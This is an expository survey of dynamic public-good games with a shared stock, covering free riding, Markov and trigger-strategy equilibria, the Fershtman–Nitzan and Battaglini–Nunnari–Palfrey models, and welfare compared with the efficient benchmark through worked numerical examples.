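# Dynamic public-good games with a shared stock: equilibrium effort and welfare against the efficient benchmark

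## What free riding on a shared stock means, and how it is measured

In a dynamic public-good game, several agents add over time to a stock that benefits all of them. The stock may be a road network, a joint project, a technology that several firms use, or the reputation of a product that several producers sell. Each agent bears the whole cost of its contributions but receives only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to free ride, that is, to leave the work to the others. Paul Samuelson (1954) and Mancur Olson (1965) started the modern study of the problem with static analyses, in which everybody contributes once. Sustained work on dynamic versions began around 1980, and the literature on them is still much smaller.

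### The static problem

Economists usually define a public good as non-rival and non-excludable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*). A good is non-rival if one person's consumption, in Samuelson's words, "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good", and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from enjoying it. National defence has both properties, whereas a toll road is excludable and a congested road is rival. The theory of shared stocks requires only that the good be public within the group, so that every member benefits from the whole stock, whoever contributed to it.

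The efficient amount of a public good satisfies the Samuelson condition, which requires that the marginal benefits, summed over all agents, equal the marginal cost. The benefits are summed because each unit serves everybody at once. A loaf of bread feeds only one buyer, so an efficient economy produces bread until the last loaf is worth its cost to the person who eats it. *Allocation and Distribution* (Bergstrom, 2002) explains that, in a diagram, one adds demand curves horizontally for a private good and vertically for a public good. A self-interested agent stops when their own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost.

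Suppose each agent values a stock of g units at 4√g, measured in money, and a unit costs 1. One more unit is worth 2/√g to each agent. An agent acting alone keeps buying as long as 2/√g exceeds 1, which takes the stock to g = 4, the single-agent level. Adding agents does not raise this level, because once the stock is at 4, no agent gains by paying for a fifth unit, whatever the size of the group. A planner who counts everyone's benefit keeps buying as long as n × 2/√g exceeds 1, where n is the number of agents, and so stops at g = 4n². Welfare in the table is the group's total benefit minus its total cost, or n × 4√g − g.

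| Agents | Stock under self-interest | Efficient stock | Welfare under self-interest | Efficient welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 36 | 20 | 36 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 36 | 100 |

How bad free riding looks depends a good deal on what one measures. Three self-interested agents end up with a ninth of the efficient stock but five ninths of the efficient welfare, because the first few units of the stock are worth the most.

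The total of 4 is also hard to change. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012), in *The Free Rider Problem*, point out that contributions in the static game are perfect substitutes, so if one agent is forced to give an extra unit, the others together give one unit less. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, found a related result in a much more general model, where a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors leaves the amount of the good unchanged. The single-agent level can also be zero. Dockner and Nishimura, in *Private Investment of a Public Project*, study agents for whom contributing is never privately worthwhile, and in the static version of their game the group provides nothing.

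Olson drew a stronger conclusion about group size, that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, separate two claims that Olson combines. Economists broadly agree that each member gives less in a larger group, but whether the group's total falls depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. In Esteban and Ray's model, where groups compete for a prize, larger groups are more likely to win whenever marginal cost rises at least as steeply as under a quadratic cost function, even if members must divide the prize.

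The worked example shows the same split if the benefit stays at 4√g but contributing a units costs an agent a²/2 instead of a. One agent alone then provides about 1.6 units, three self-interested agents provide 3.3 and five provide 4.6. The efficient amounts rise faster, to 6.9 for three agents and 13.6 for five, so the group's share of the efficient amount drops from 48 to 34 per cent. In this example, Olson was right that larger groups fall further short of the optimum, although they still produce more.

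All these calculations assume that money is worth the same to everybody at every level of wealth, which economists call quasilinear utility. Under this assumption, there is a single efficient amount that does not depend on who is rich, and payoffs can be added across agents. Bergstrom uses the assumption freely in teaching but regards it as unrealistic, because it implies that rich and poor communities would choose the same public goods.

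### Adding time

The dynamic problem adds two parameters to the static one. The depreciation rate d is the fraction of the stock that wears out each period, so this period's stock equals (1 − d) times last period's stock plus everyone's new contributions. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff next period, and it is close to 1 for patient agents.

The efficiency rule changes only slightly, because a unit bought today leaves 1 − d units tomorrow that the group does not have to buy. That saving is worth δ(1 − d) today, so holding a unit for one period costs 1 − δ(1 − d) rather than 1. In Battaglini and colleagues' model, the planner raises the stock until the summed marginal benefit per period equals this holding cost, and a single agent stops when their own marginal benefit equals it. When δ = 0, meaning nobody cares about the future, both rules reduce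 to the static ones.

Suppose the benefit in the static example is spread over time, so that each of three agents receives 0.4√g every period, with δ = 0.9 and no depreciation. The discounted stream is worth ten times its first instalment, or 4√g, so the single-agent level is again 4 and the efficient stock is again 36. If a tenth of the stock wears out each period, the holding cost rises from 0.10 to 0.19, the single-agent level falls to 1.1, and the efficient stock falls to about 10.

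The behavior of self-interested agents is harder to work out in the dynamic game because they watch the stock and respond to it. An agent who contributes today raises the stock that others see tomorrow, and they may respond by contributing less. Part of the agent's contribution then replaces what the others would have contributed. Nunnari (2012), in *Essays on Dynamic Political Economy*, distinguishes this dynamic free riding, first shown in the Fershtman–Nitzan game of 1991, from static free riding, in which an agent ignores the benefit to others. But if agents expect a higher stock to draw in more contributions, each has an extra reason to contribute, and Nunnari shows that the group's stock can then settle above the single-agent level.

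Delay is a separate loss that does not arise in the static game. In Dockner and Nishimura's model, the planner adds all of the missing stock in one step. In Battaglini and colleagues' model, the planner has a limited income each period and spends all of it on the public good until the stock reaches its target. Self-interested agents often contribute in small steps, or, when a single indivisible contribution would be enough, each waits for someone else to make it (a war of attrition).

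Equilibrium effort also depends on what agents can observe. Dockner and Nishimura compare two groups with identical costs and benefits. In one, agents see only their own contributions, so each can only fix a schedule in advance, taking the others' schedules as given, and the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes. In the other, everyone can see the accumulated total, and there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes. Many real cases lie between these. When the result of effort depends partly on chance, agents cannot tell whether a low total means that somebody shirked or that everybody was unlucky. Economists call this imperfect monitoring.

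### Three kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans from which no agent gains by departing alone. In games that unfold over time, economists usually also require the plans to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, which excludes threats that nobody would want to carry out. Many equilibria still meet this requirement, and much of the disagreement about how badly groups free ride is about which of them to take seriously.

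In a Markov equilibrium each agent's action depends only on the current stock, so agents behave the same way after any two histories that led to the same stock, regardless of who contributed. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, give the general definition, in which agents condition only on past events that still affect payoffs. They defend the concept on the grounds that Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rationality, treat bygones as bygones, and often cut a large set of equilibria down to a few. Battaglini and colleagues add a reason specific to public goods: in a large and anonymous group, it is natural to suppose that nobody's behaviour depends on what one particular member did.

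Ariel Rubinstein objects that assuming players behave simply also means assuming they don't learn. In a passage that Maskin and Tirole reprint, he imagines a bargainer whose strategy is always to demand half. The other side must keep expecting that demand even after seeing the bargainer ask for more seventeen times in a row. Maskin and Tirole argue that the example really describes people who are unsure of each other's preferences, which calls for a version of the equilibrium concept in which beliefs can change.

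In a history-dependent equilibrium, agents reward or punish past conduct. Take three agents with the original benefit of 4√g and unit cost of 1, and let the good perish after each period so that the same game repeats. Under efficient play, each agent contributes 12 and gets a payoff of 24 − 12 = 12 per period. An agent who gives nothing while the others still contribute 12 each gets 4√24, or about 19.6, for one period. If the group then reverts permanently to the static outcome, in which the agents contribute 4 units in total and split the cost equally, each agent's payoff falls to about 6.7 per period. An agent facing this punishment has no incentive to stop contributing if the discount factor δ is at least 0.59.

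That equilibrium is strongly symmetric, meaning that all agents behave identically after every history, including one in which an agent cheated. Punishment therefore hurts the innocent as much as the offender. A group that can single out the offender can punish more harshly by leaving the offender to pay for all 4 units forever while the others pay nothing. This is also an equilibrium of the static game, since the offender prefers buying 4 units to having none and the others have no reason to add a fifth. The offender then gets 4 per period and the others 8, and a δ of 0.49 is enough to keep everybody contributing. Restricting attention to strongly symmetric equilibria excludes this harsher punishment, so the restriction makes most sense where agents cannot tell who cheated.

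The folk theorem generalises the example. In its broad form, it holds that sufficiently patient agents who observe each other's actions can sustain efficient play, along with a wide range of other outcomes, many of them bad. Economists have extended it beyond simple repetition. In *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, Escobar and Toikka (2013) let each player's payoffs change over time in ways that only that player sees. If players can talk and observe actions, then in almost all such games they can get arbitrarily close, as δ approaches 1, to any efficient outcome that gives each player more than a certain guaranteed minimum.

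Punishing free riders is difficult in practice when the good is public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that one party to an exchange can walk away if the other tries to cheat, whereas contributors to a collective good who withdraw in protest damage their own interests. In the example, punishers fall from 12 to 6.7 in one version and to 8 in the other. In principle, as Nunnari writes of durable goods, such carrot-and-stick strategies could overcome both static and dynamic free riding. Whether real groups coordinate on them is an empirical question.

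### Three yardsticks

One can compare an equilibrium with the efficient benchmark by effort, by final stock or by welfare.

The agents' contributions have to be compared with what the planner would contribute at the same stock. Comparing them at the same date is misleading, because a planner who finished the job in the first period contributes nothing in the tenth, when a slow group is still contributing.

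The final stock is the steady state, the level at which accumulation settles. It is the easiest of the three to calculate and the most common in the literature, but an efficient steady state matters little if the group never reaches it. Dockner and Nishimura's model has this problem. They show that if agents are patient enough, there is a Markov equilibrium whose steady state equals the planner's stock, and they conclude that rational private investment can provide the good efficiently. But the slope of their equation for next period's stock, evaluated at that steady state, is 1 + r, where r is the interest rate. A slope above 1 means that any small gap between the stock and the steady state widens each period, so a group that starts slightly short of the efficient stock drifts further below it.

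Welfare, the sum of all agents' discounted payoffs, depends on both the level of the stock and how long it takes to build. Nunnari finds equilibria whose steady state approaches the efficient one as agents become more patient, although investment along the way is inefficiently slow and the stock typically reaches its final level only in the limit. Delay can reduce welfare substantially. In the example with δ = 0.9 and no depreciation, three agents who buy 36 units immediately obtain a welfare of 36. If they buy the same 36 units six periods later, benefits and costs both shift by six periods and welfare falls to 36 × 0.9⁶, or about 19. This is less than the 20 they would obtain by buying only 4 units immediately and none afterward.

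## Steady contributions with rising marginal cost: the Fershtman–Nitzan game

When each further unit of effort costs more than the last, even a planner builds the stock gradually, because one large contribution costs more than the same amount spread over time. Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, studied self-interested agents in this setting, in continuous time with no final date. They found that free riding gets worse when agents can observe the group's accumulated contributions and respond to them. Later authors found that this result depends on how the agents respond.

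### The game and its steady states

There are n identical agents. The stock G grows with their combined contributions and wears out at rate d, so its change per unit of time is x₁ + … + xₙ − dG. Each agent discounts the future at rate r and receives a flow payoff of

aG − G²/2 − x²/2,

where x is the agent's own contribution. One more unit of stock is worth a − G to each agent, so everybody wants more of the good until the stock reaches a. One more unit of contribution costs x. The worked example has two agents, with r and d both equal to 1.

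An extra unit of stock produces a stream of benefits that fades at rate d as the unit wears out, and agents discount the stream at rate r. In a steady state, the stream is therefore worth (a − G)/(r + d) to each agent. The planner counts all n agents and sets x = n(a − G)/(r + d). Keeping the stock constant also requires nx = dG, and combining the two conditions gives an efficient steady state of

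G = a × n²/(n² + d(r + d)).

In the example this is 4a/6, or 0.667a.

Now suppose the agents commit to fixed contribution schedules (open-loop strategies). Each agent counts only their own benefit and sets x = (a − G)/(r + d), so the steady state is G = a × n/(n + d(r + d)), or 0.500a in the example. A single agent would stop at 0.333a. Two agents maintain a larger stock because marginal cost rises with each agent's own effort, and splitting the effort lowers the marginal cost of maintaining any given stock.

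Feedback strategies let contributions depend on the current stock. Fershtman and Nitzan looked for a Markov equilibrium in which the dependence is linear, x = k − mG. To find k and m, let V(G) be the value of the game to one agent when the stock is G. The agent contributes until marginal cost equals the value of another unit, so x = V′(G), and V must satisfy the Bellman equation

rV = aG − G²/2 − x²/2 + x(nx − dG).

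The right-hand side is the current payoff plus the rate at which V changes as the stock moves. Differentiating with respect to G gives

(r + d)x = a − G + [(2n − 1)x − dG]x′,

where x′ is the slope of the contribution rule. Putting x = k − mG into this equation and matching terms yields (2n − 1)m² + (r + 2d)m = 1 and k = a/(r + d + (2n − 1)m). In the example m is 0.264 and k is 0.358a, and the stock settles where 2(k − mG) = G, at 0.469a.

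| Two agents, r = d = 1 | Efficient | Committed schedules | Linear response to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's contribution at an empty stock | 0.667a | 0.390a | 0.358a |
| Steady state | 0.667a | 0.500a | 0.469a |
| Group welfare from an empty stock | 0.444a² | 0.399a² | 0.385a² |

With linear responses, the agents begin with 54 per cent of the efficient effort, end with 70 per cent of the efficient stock and obtain 87 per cent of the efficient welfare. Most of the shortfall in the stock comes from static free riding, which lowers the stock from 0.667a to 0.500a even under commitment. Dynamic free riding lowers it by a further 0.031a.

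### Why responding to the stock lowers it

Under the linear rule, an extra unit of stock causes each of the other agents to contribute m less per unit of time, so the unit fades at rate d + (n − 1)m instead of d. Each agent's steady contribution is

x = (a − G)/(r + d + (n − 1)m),

which is smaller than under commitment at any given stock. With fixed schedules the term (n − 1)m disappears, because nothing an agent does today can change what the others give tomorrow.

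The other agents' response to the stock has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the example, two agents who commit to schedules and discount at 1.264 follow the same path as two agents who respond to the stock and discount at 1. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* proves more generally that a linear Markov equilibrium matches an open-loop equilibrium with a suitably adjusted discount rate.

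Itaya and Shimomura (2001) extended the comparison beyond quadratic payoffs. According to Marsiliani and Renström's *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Dynamic Economy*, Itaya and Shimomura found that the open-loop steady state almost matches the outcome of a static game in which each agent takes the others' contributions as fixed, and that the feedback steady state almost matches the outcome of one in which agents expect the others to react. Economists had long assumed such expected reactions, called conjectural variations, in static models. Itaya and Shimomura argue that they can be read as a summary of a dynamic equilibrium.

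Commitment would help both agents, but assuming it is hard to justify when they can see the stock. In *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, de Zeeuw (2024) asks why agents who observe the current situation would not reconsider their plans, and why the others would not expect them to. An open-loop schedule is a best response along the planned path, but not necessarily after someone departs from it. De Zeeuw still sees a use for the open-loop concept where observing the stock and revising plans is costly.

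### The same game with a stock of pollution

Much of the later theory concerns a harmful stock. In *International Pollution Control* (Dockner and Van Long 1991; journal article 1993), two countries benefit from production but suffer from the pollution that both add to a common stock. In de Zeeuw's version for n countries, each country emits y and receives a flow payoff of βy − y²/2 − s²/2, where s is the pollution stock and damage has unit weight.

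A change of variables turns this into the Fershtman–Nitzan game. Let a = nβ/d, the level pollution would reach if every country ignored the damage. The public good is then the pollution avoided, G = a − s, and a contribution is the emissions a country gives up, x = β − y. The good grows with these cuts and depreciates at rate d, and the payoff is unchanged apart from a constant. For two countries with r = d = 1, de Zeeuw's formulas give pollution stocks of 0.333a under cooperation, 0.500a under commitment and 0.531a with linear responses. Subtracting each from a gives the three steady states in the table.

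Dynamic free riding also appears in Dockner and Van Long's model. When one country cuts its emissions, its neighbour follows its own linear rule and pollutes more.

### Nonlinear strategies

Linearity was an assumption. The differentiated Bellman equation relates the slope x′ to x and G, but it does not fix a starting point for the contribution rule, so many curves satisfy it. At a steady state of the two-agent example, each agent contributes G/2, and the equation reduces to

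x′ = 4 − 2a/G.

The linear rule has a slope of −0.264 and a steady state of 0.469a. With a slope of zero, agents do not respond to small changes in the stock, and the steady state is 0.500a, the same as under commitment. Any higher steady state requires a positive slope, so each agent expects the others to contribute more when the stock is larger. Contributions also rise with the stock in the equilibrium that Dockner and Nishimura found for linear contribution costs.

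If the two agents' combined contributions rise faster with the stock than depreciation does, a small accidental increase in the stock leads to further increases, and the steady state is unstable. Stability therefore requires 2x′ < 1, which holds for stocks below 4a/7, or 0.571a. This limit is well above the linear outcome but below the efficient 0.667a.

More patient agents can get closer to the efficient steady state. With r = 0.1 instead of 1, the limit is 0.769a and the efficient steady state is 0.784a, and both tend to 0.8a as r approaches zero. Dockner and Van Long proved the corresponding result for pollution and stressed that it doesn't require trigger strategies or any other form of retaliation. The result resembles the folk theorem, but here agents condition only on the stock.

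Wirl (1996), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, allowed nonlinear strategies in the Fershtman–Nitzan game. Dockner and Nishimura report that every agent is better off in his nonlinear equilibria than in the linear one. The pessimistic 1991 result therefore describes the linear equilibrium, which is the worst of those Wirl considered.

One technical objection to these findings is that many of the strategies are defined for only part of the range of possible stocks. They do not specify what agents do if someone pushes the stock outside that part, so nobody can calculate whether an agent would gain by pushing it there, and it is unclear in what sense the strategies form an equilibrium. In addition, de Zeeuw notes that the pollution stock converges to the best steady state in Dockner and Van Long's family only if it starts above that state and within a certain distance of it.

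### Strategies that jump

Jaakkola and Wagener (2020), in *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, let contributions jump at particular stock levels. Earlier authors had mostly excluded jumps because a jump can leave the path of the stock, and therefore the payoffs, undefined. Jaakkola and Wagener defined the path and payoffs for these cases and constructed every symmetric Markov equilibrium in which an agent's value changes continuously with the stock. In their pollution model, only one of these equilibria has a continuous strategy, and every other one is at least as good for all agents from every starting stock.

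In *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, Jaakkola and Wagener (2026) later proved the same ranking for the linear-quadratic pollution game, where the continuous strategy is the linear one. The linear strategy does worst because, at every stock, the other players clean up more of an extra unit of pollution than they would in any other equilibrium. Each polluter therefore faces the lowest private cost of polluting.

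To apply the construction to the two-agent example, suppose the group inherits the efficient stock of 0.667a and each agent contributes the 0.333a needed to maintain it. If the stock falls slightly below this level, each agent cuts their contribution by about one unit for every unit of shortfall, and the stock keeps falling until it settles near 0.495a. If the stock rises above 0.667a, each agent immediately cuts their contribution to about 0.111a, which brings the stock back down.

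If one agent gives less, the other now gives less too. Near the target, the other agent's rule has a slope of +1, so the agent discounts the benefits of an extra unit at a rate of 1 instead of r + d = 2. The agent's best contribution is then (a − G)/1, or 0.333a, the same as the planner's choice.

This works much like a trigger strategy, in which agents punish a deviation by abandoning cooperation. Here, though, agents respond to the stock, which reflects past contributions, so they need not remember who did what. Restricting attention to Markov equilibria therefore still allows punishment, but not punishment aimed at a particular person.

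The threat is less useful to a group that has yet to build the stock. Under this strategy, agents let the stock decline whenever it is below the target, so a group that starts with nothing never reaches 0.667a. The best symmetric Markov equilibrium for such a group leads to 0.571a, and the last part of the approach is very slow. Welfare is then 0.392a², or 88 per cent of the efficient level, compared with 87 per cent in the linear equilibrium and 90 per cent under commitment. The gain over the linear equilibrium is small, even though the steady state is much better, because most of the improvement comes late and these agents discount heavily.

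Jaakkola and Wagener report far larger gains in a stylised climate calibration with five major powers and a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year. They measure welfare on a scale from a world that ignores climate damage to one with full cooperation. The linear equilibrium achieves a little over half of the possible gain, while the best equilibrium for each starting stock achieves 80 to 100 per cent. In the best equilibrium from today's stock, countries emit more than under the linear rule for 13 years, then abruptly cut emissions to a level that holds the stock constant.

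The starting point explains much of the difference from the two-agent example. The calibration begins with 0.5 trillion tonnes of carbon, half the efficient long-run level. In public-good terms, the group starts with more of the good than it will eventually keep. It needs to stop the good from running down too far, and the threat of further decline is well suited to that.

The ranking has an exception. If pollution is already high and every other country emits heavily, a single country may be unable to reverse the rise in the stock, so heavy emission becomes a best response for every country. In such traps, value drops suddenly at some stock level, and the outcome can be worse than the linear equilibrium.

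Agents also might not coordinate on the better equilibria. Jaakkola and Wagener argued in 2020 that agents who understand the game and can talk beforehand should never play the continuous equilibrium. But no single equilibrium is best at every stock level, so a group that has agreed on one may later want to renegotiate, which would weaken the threats that support it. Jaakkola and Wagener also acknowledged that abrupt policy changes may be unrealistic when adjustment is costly, and their model omits adjustment costs.

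### Larger groups

With linear responses, larger groups accumulate more in total even though each member gives less. The table shows the steady state for r = d = 1.

| Agents | Efficient | Committed schedules | Linear response to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333a | 0.333a | 0.333a |
| 2 | 0.667a | 0.500a | 0.469a |
| 5 | 0.926a | 0.714a | 0.639a |
| 10 | 0.980a | 0.833a | 0.742a |

Each agent's steady contribution falls from 0.235a in a group of two to 0.074a in a group of ten. Dynamic free riding causes 16 per cent of the shortfall in the stock with two agents and 38 per cent with ten, because an extra unit leads nine other agents to contribute less rather than one.

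In other settings, the total can fall as the population grows. In Marsiliani and Renström's model, people save private capital and choose how much to spend on a public good at each date, so they respond to one another's wealth instead of to a public stock. When one person saves more, the others consume more privately and give less. This discourages saving, and the effect can strengthen as the population grows. In one of their examples, the public good increases with population only up to (1 − α)/α people, where α is capital's share of output. If that share is one third, the public good peaks at a population of two.

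Their model also contains a case in which feedback does better than commitment. If private consumption is an inferior good, meaning that people buy less of it as they grow richer, extra saving by one person leads the others to give more. Everyone then saves more than they would under commitment, and the public good is larger. As with the nonlinear strategies, the result depends on whether agents expect a higher stock, in this case of capital, to raise or lower contributions.

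### Subsidies

A government that wants to correct the shortfall needs to know which strategies the agents use. Yanase (2006), in *Dynamic Voluntary Provision of Public Goods and Optimal Steady‐State Subsidies*, derived subsidy rules that bring the group to the efficient steady state. The rule is simple for open-loop strategies, but under Markov strategies the right subsidy depends on the economy's parameters in a complicated way.

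In the worked example, suppose the government refunds a fixed share of each agent's contribution cost and funds the refund with a tax that does not depend on behaviour. Under commitment, a refund of (n − 1)/n, or one half for two agents, makes each agent act as the planner would at every date. To set this refund, the government needs to know only the size of the group.

If agents follow linear rules instead, the same refund takes the stock only to 0.619a, and reaching 0.667a requires a refund of about 61 per cent. Lowering the cost of contributing makes agents respond more strongly to the stock, so the subsidy increases some of the dynamic free riding it is meant to offset. To set the right rate, the government has to predict that response, which depends on the discount rate, the depreciation rate and the shapes of the benefit and cost functions.

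### Random noise

Real stocks also change for reasons unrelated to contributions. Wang and Ewald (2010), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods with uncertainty*, added continuous random shocks to the Fershtman–Nitzan game. Agents use the same type of strategy as under certainty when the size of the shocks depends on the current stock, but the results are qualitatively different when it depends on how much agents contribute. Wang and Ewald conclude that uncertainty adds to the free-rider effect in both cases.

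In the two-agent example, shocks proportional to the stock make the linear response steeper. If their standard deviation over one unit of time is about half the stock, m rises from 0.264 to 0.279 and the average long-run stock falls from 0.469a to 0.453a. But the planner would also hold less, 0.639a instead of 0.667a, because a larger stock brings larger swings, which reduce the expected benefit when the benefit function is quadratic. The group's stock is therefore still about 70 per cent of the efficient stock. At least in this example, uncertainty lowers the stock mostly because holding less is a sensible response to risk, not because free riding gets worse.

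Noise could be a greater problem for strategies that jump, since a random shock can push the stock past the point where cooperation breaks down. Jaakkola and Wagener note that some earlier equilibria of this type, which Dutta and Sundaram (1993) built in discrete time, disappear under even a vanishing amount of noise. They conjecture that small shocks would only smooth out the jumps in their own equilibria, but leave the proof to future work.

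## A durable good that can or cannot be withdrawn: Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey

In the Fershtman–Nitzan game, even a planner builds the stock gradually, because marginal cost rises with effort. In *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014) studied a game in which a unit of the good always costs one unit of consumption. A planner then has no reason to go slowly, so any delay in equilibrium comes from self-interest.

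The game can also be used to compare goods that agents can take back with goods that they cannot. Villagers can fell a common forest for private use, and people have dug up cobblestone roads to build houses, but nobody can turn a bridge back into consumption. A planner would treat both kinds of good alike, but among self-interested agents the difference can change the final stock by a factor of nine or more.

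Each period, n agents split an income of W equally, and each divides their share between consumption and the good. An agent's payoff for the period is their consumption plus u(g), where g is the stock after everyone has contributed and u rises at a decreasing rate. As before, d is the depreciation rate and δ the discount factor. If contributions are reversible, an agent may also withdraw up to 1/n of the stock and consume it. If they are irreversible, only depreciation can reduce the stock.

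The worked example comes from a laboratory experiment in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016). Each agent receives a benefit of 4√g every period, δ is 0.75, and the good does not depreciate. The group's income per period is 60 for three agents and 80 for five.

### The planner invests at full speed and then stops

The planner's target again equates the summed marginal benefit with the cost of holding a unit for one period:

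n × u′(g) = 1 − δ(1 − d).

In the example, the marginal benefit to each agent is 2/√g and the holding cost is 0.25. The efficient stock is therefore 576 for three agents and 1,600 for five.

Payoffs are linear in consumption, so the group gains nothing by spreading its sacrifices over time. Below the target, each unit of the good is worth more to the group than the consumption given up for it, and waiting only delays the benefits. The planner therefore spends all income on the good until the stock reaches the target, which takes ten periods with three agents and twenty with five. After that, the planner buys only enough to replace depreciation. The planner never wants to withdraw anything while building the stock, so a ban on withdrawals would not change the plan.

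### The range of equilibria when agents can withdraw

Self-interested agents have to predict how the group will respond to a larger stock. Suppose one extra unit of stock today makes the stock s units larger next period. Of the extra unit, 1 − d survives depreciation. The group keeps s of that in the stock and consumes the rest in equal shares, so each agent consumes an extra (1 − d − s)/n.

Each agent also values the s extra units of stock at 1 apiece. An agent who is free to contribute a little more or a little less must be indifferent between a unit of stock and a unit of consumption. The same indifference today requires that the benefit of a contribution this period plus its discounted value next period equal its cost:

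u′(g) + δ[(1 − d − s)/n + s] = 1.

Nunnari derives this condition by differentiating each agent's value function. It determines the slope s that agents must expect at each stock level.

In a Markov equilibrium where a larger stock today never leads to a smaller stock tomorrow, s cannot be negative. It also cannot exceed 1 at a stable steady state. Setting s to 0 and to 1 gives the two ends of the range:

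- At the lowest steady state, u′(g) = 1 − δ(1 − d)/n.
- At the highest steady state, u′(g) = 1 − δ(1 − d/n).

Every stock in between is also a steady state of some equilibrium. The condition fixes how steeply the next stock must respond to the current one, but not where the stock settles. For any chosen steady state in the range, the slopes determine how agents must behave at nearby stocks. The nonlinear equilibria of the Fershtman–Nitzan game arise in a similar way, although here the result holds for a broad class of benefit functions.

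In the example, the lowest steady state is about 7.1 for three agents, where it satisfies 2/√g = 0.75, and about 5.5 for five agents. The highest is 64 in both cases. All are far below the efficient stocks.

At the lowest steady state, the group returns to the same stock next period whatever anyone adds today. An agent who contributes an extra unit enjoys its benefits for one period, then gets back only 1/n of it when the group withdraws it. As the group grows, this share approaches zero and the lowest steady state approaches 4, the amount that agents would provide if they did not care about the future.

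The lowest steady state is also the only one in which agents strictly prefer their equilibrium contributions. In each of the other equilibria, an agent is indifferent over a range of contributions and chooses the amount that keeps everyone else indifferent. Because the agent gains nothing by choosing that amount over nearby ones, the higher equilibria are less convincing as predictions, even though they meet the formal definition.

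If a larger stock today can lead to a smaller one tomorrow, the stock may settle even lower. In their 2012 working paper, Battaglini and colleagues construct equilibria in which the stock alternates above and below a steady state before settling there, and others in which it cycles forever. For three agents in the example, their formula gives a lower bound of about 2.6 on stable steady states, which is below even the static level of 4. Agents leave such a valuable good undersupplied because they expect the others to respond to an extra unit by withdrawing more than one unit.

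### When contributions discourage others and when they encourage them

An agent acting alone stops contributing where u′(g) = 1 − δ(1 − d). The equilibrium condition reduces to this rule when s = 1 − d, meaning that whatever survives of an extra unit stays in the stock and nobody changes their contribution because of it. Each agent then gets the same return from contributing as an agent acting alone.

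If s is below 1 − d, the others respond to an extra unit by contributing less or withdrawing more. This dynamic free riding produces steady states below the single-agent level. If s is above 1 − d, the others respond by contributing more, and the steady state is above the single-agent level.

With depreciation, both cases are possible. If a tenth of the stock in the example wears out each period, a single agent stops at 37.9, while three agents can settle anywhere from 6.7 to 52.9. At the top of the range, the group replaces the tenth of each extra unit that wears out, so the unit lasts forever and the agent who bought it pays only a third of its upkeep.

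A larger group widens the range in both directions, and with five agents it runs from 5.3 to 57.0. The lower end falls because each contributor recovers a smaller share of what the group withdraws, and the upper end rises because more people share the upkeep. Whether a larger group helps or harms therefore depends on which equilibrium the agents play.

Without depreciation, encouragement disappears, because it would require s to exceed 1, which would make the steady state unstable. The upper end of the range is therefore the single-agent level, which is why the range in the original example stops at 64 for groups of any size.

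### Why low equilibria unravel when nobody can withdraw

In the equilibria where a larger stock never leads to a smaller one, a group that starts with nothing never withdraws on its way to the steady state. A ban on withdrawals can still matter, because these equilibria depend on what agents expect to happen if somebody contributes too much, and those expected responses include withdrawals.

Suppose three agents share a durable good that does not depreciate, and the stock settles at 16 in equilibrium. An extra unit gives each agent a benefit of 0.5 per period. If withdrawals are allowed, the slope at this stock is also 0.5, so the group withdraws half of any extra unit in the next period. The contributor's third of that half is worth 0.17, and the half that remains in the stock is worth 0.5. Discounted by 0.75, these add up to 0.5. Adding the first period's benefit of 0.5 makes the unit worth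 exactly its cost of 1, so no agent gains by adding to the stock.

Now suppose withdrawals are impossible. At the steady state nobody is contributing, so the others cannot respond to an extra unit by contributing less, and they can no longer withdraw it. The unit stays forever and gives the contributor 0.5 every period, which is worth 0.5/0.25 = 2. An agent can buy it for 1, so the group will not remain at 16.

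The same argument rules out every other steady state below 64. A permanent extra unit is worth 8/√g to the agent who buys it, which exceeds 1 until the stock reaches 64. Agents at lower stocks anticipate this and contribute more because they know the others cannot later consume what they add. Nunnari describes irreversibility as a kind of commitment device. It protects each agent's contribution from the other agents and from that agent's own future self.

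Depreciation weakens the protection that irreversibility gives to contributions. The group must keep replacing what wears out to hold the stock steady, so if one agent adds a unit, the others can offset part of it by replacing less, without withdrawing anything. Some steady states below the single-agent level therefore remain. The faster the good wears out, the more the others can offset.

Nunnari constructs an equilibrium for any depreciation rate. In this equilibrium, contributions shrink as the stock grows and fall smoothly to zero when it reaches the single-agent level. With depreciation, the stock settles somewhat lower, where contributions just replace what depreciates. The table applies this construction to three agents with δ = 0.75.

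| Depreciation per period | Lowest steady state with withdrawals | Nunnari's steady state without withdrawals | Single-agent level | Highest steady state with withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | 19.5 | 37.9 | 52.9 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| 0.1% | 7.1 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Other equilibria without withdrawals may have different steady states, but none can be higher than the highest steady state with withdrawals. Nunnari also proves that a lower bound on these steady states rises to that upper limit as depreciation goes to zero, which leaves a single steady state. But the convergence is fairly slow. With depreciation of 1 per cent, the constructed equilibrium still settles more than a fifth below the single-agent level.

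### How much irreversibility is worth

The next table uses the earlier example without depreciation. Welfare is the group's discounted payoff minus what it would get by consuming all its income.

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient stock | 576 | 1,600 |
| Lowest steady state with withdrawals | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Steady state without withdrawals | 64 | 64 |
| Efficient welfare | 449 | 1,002 |
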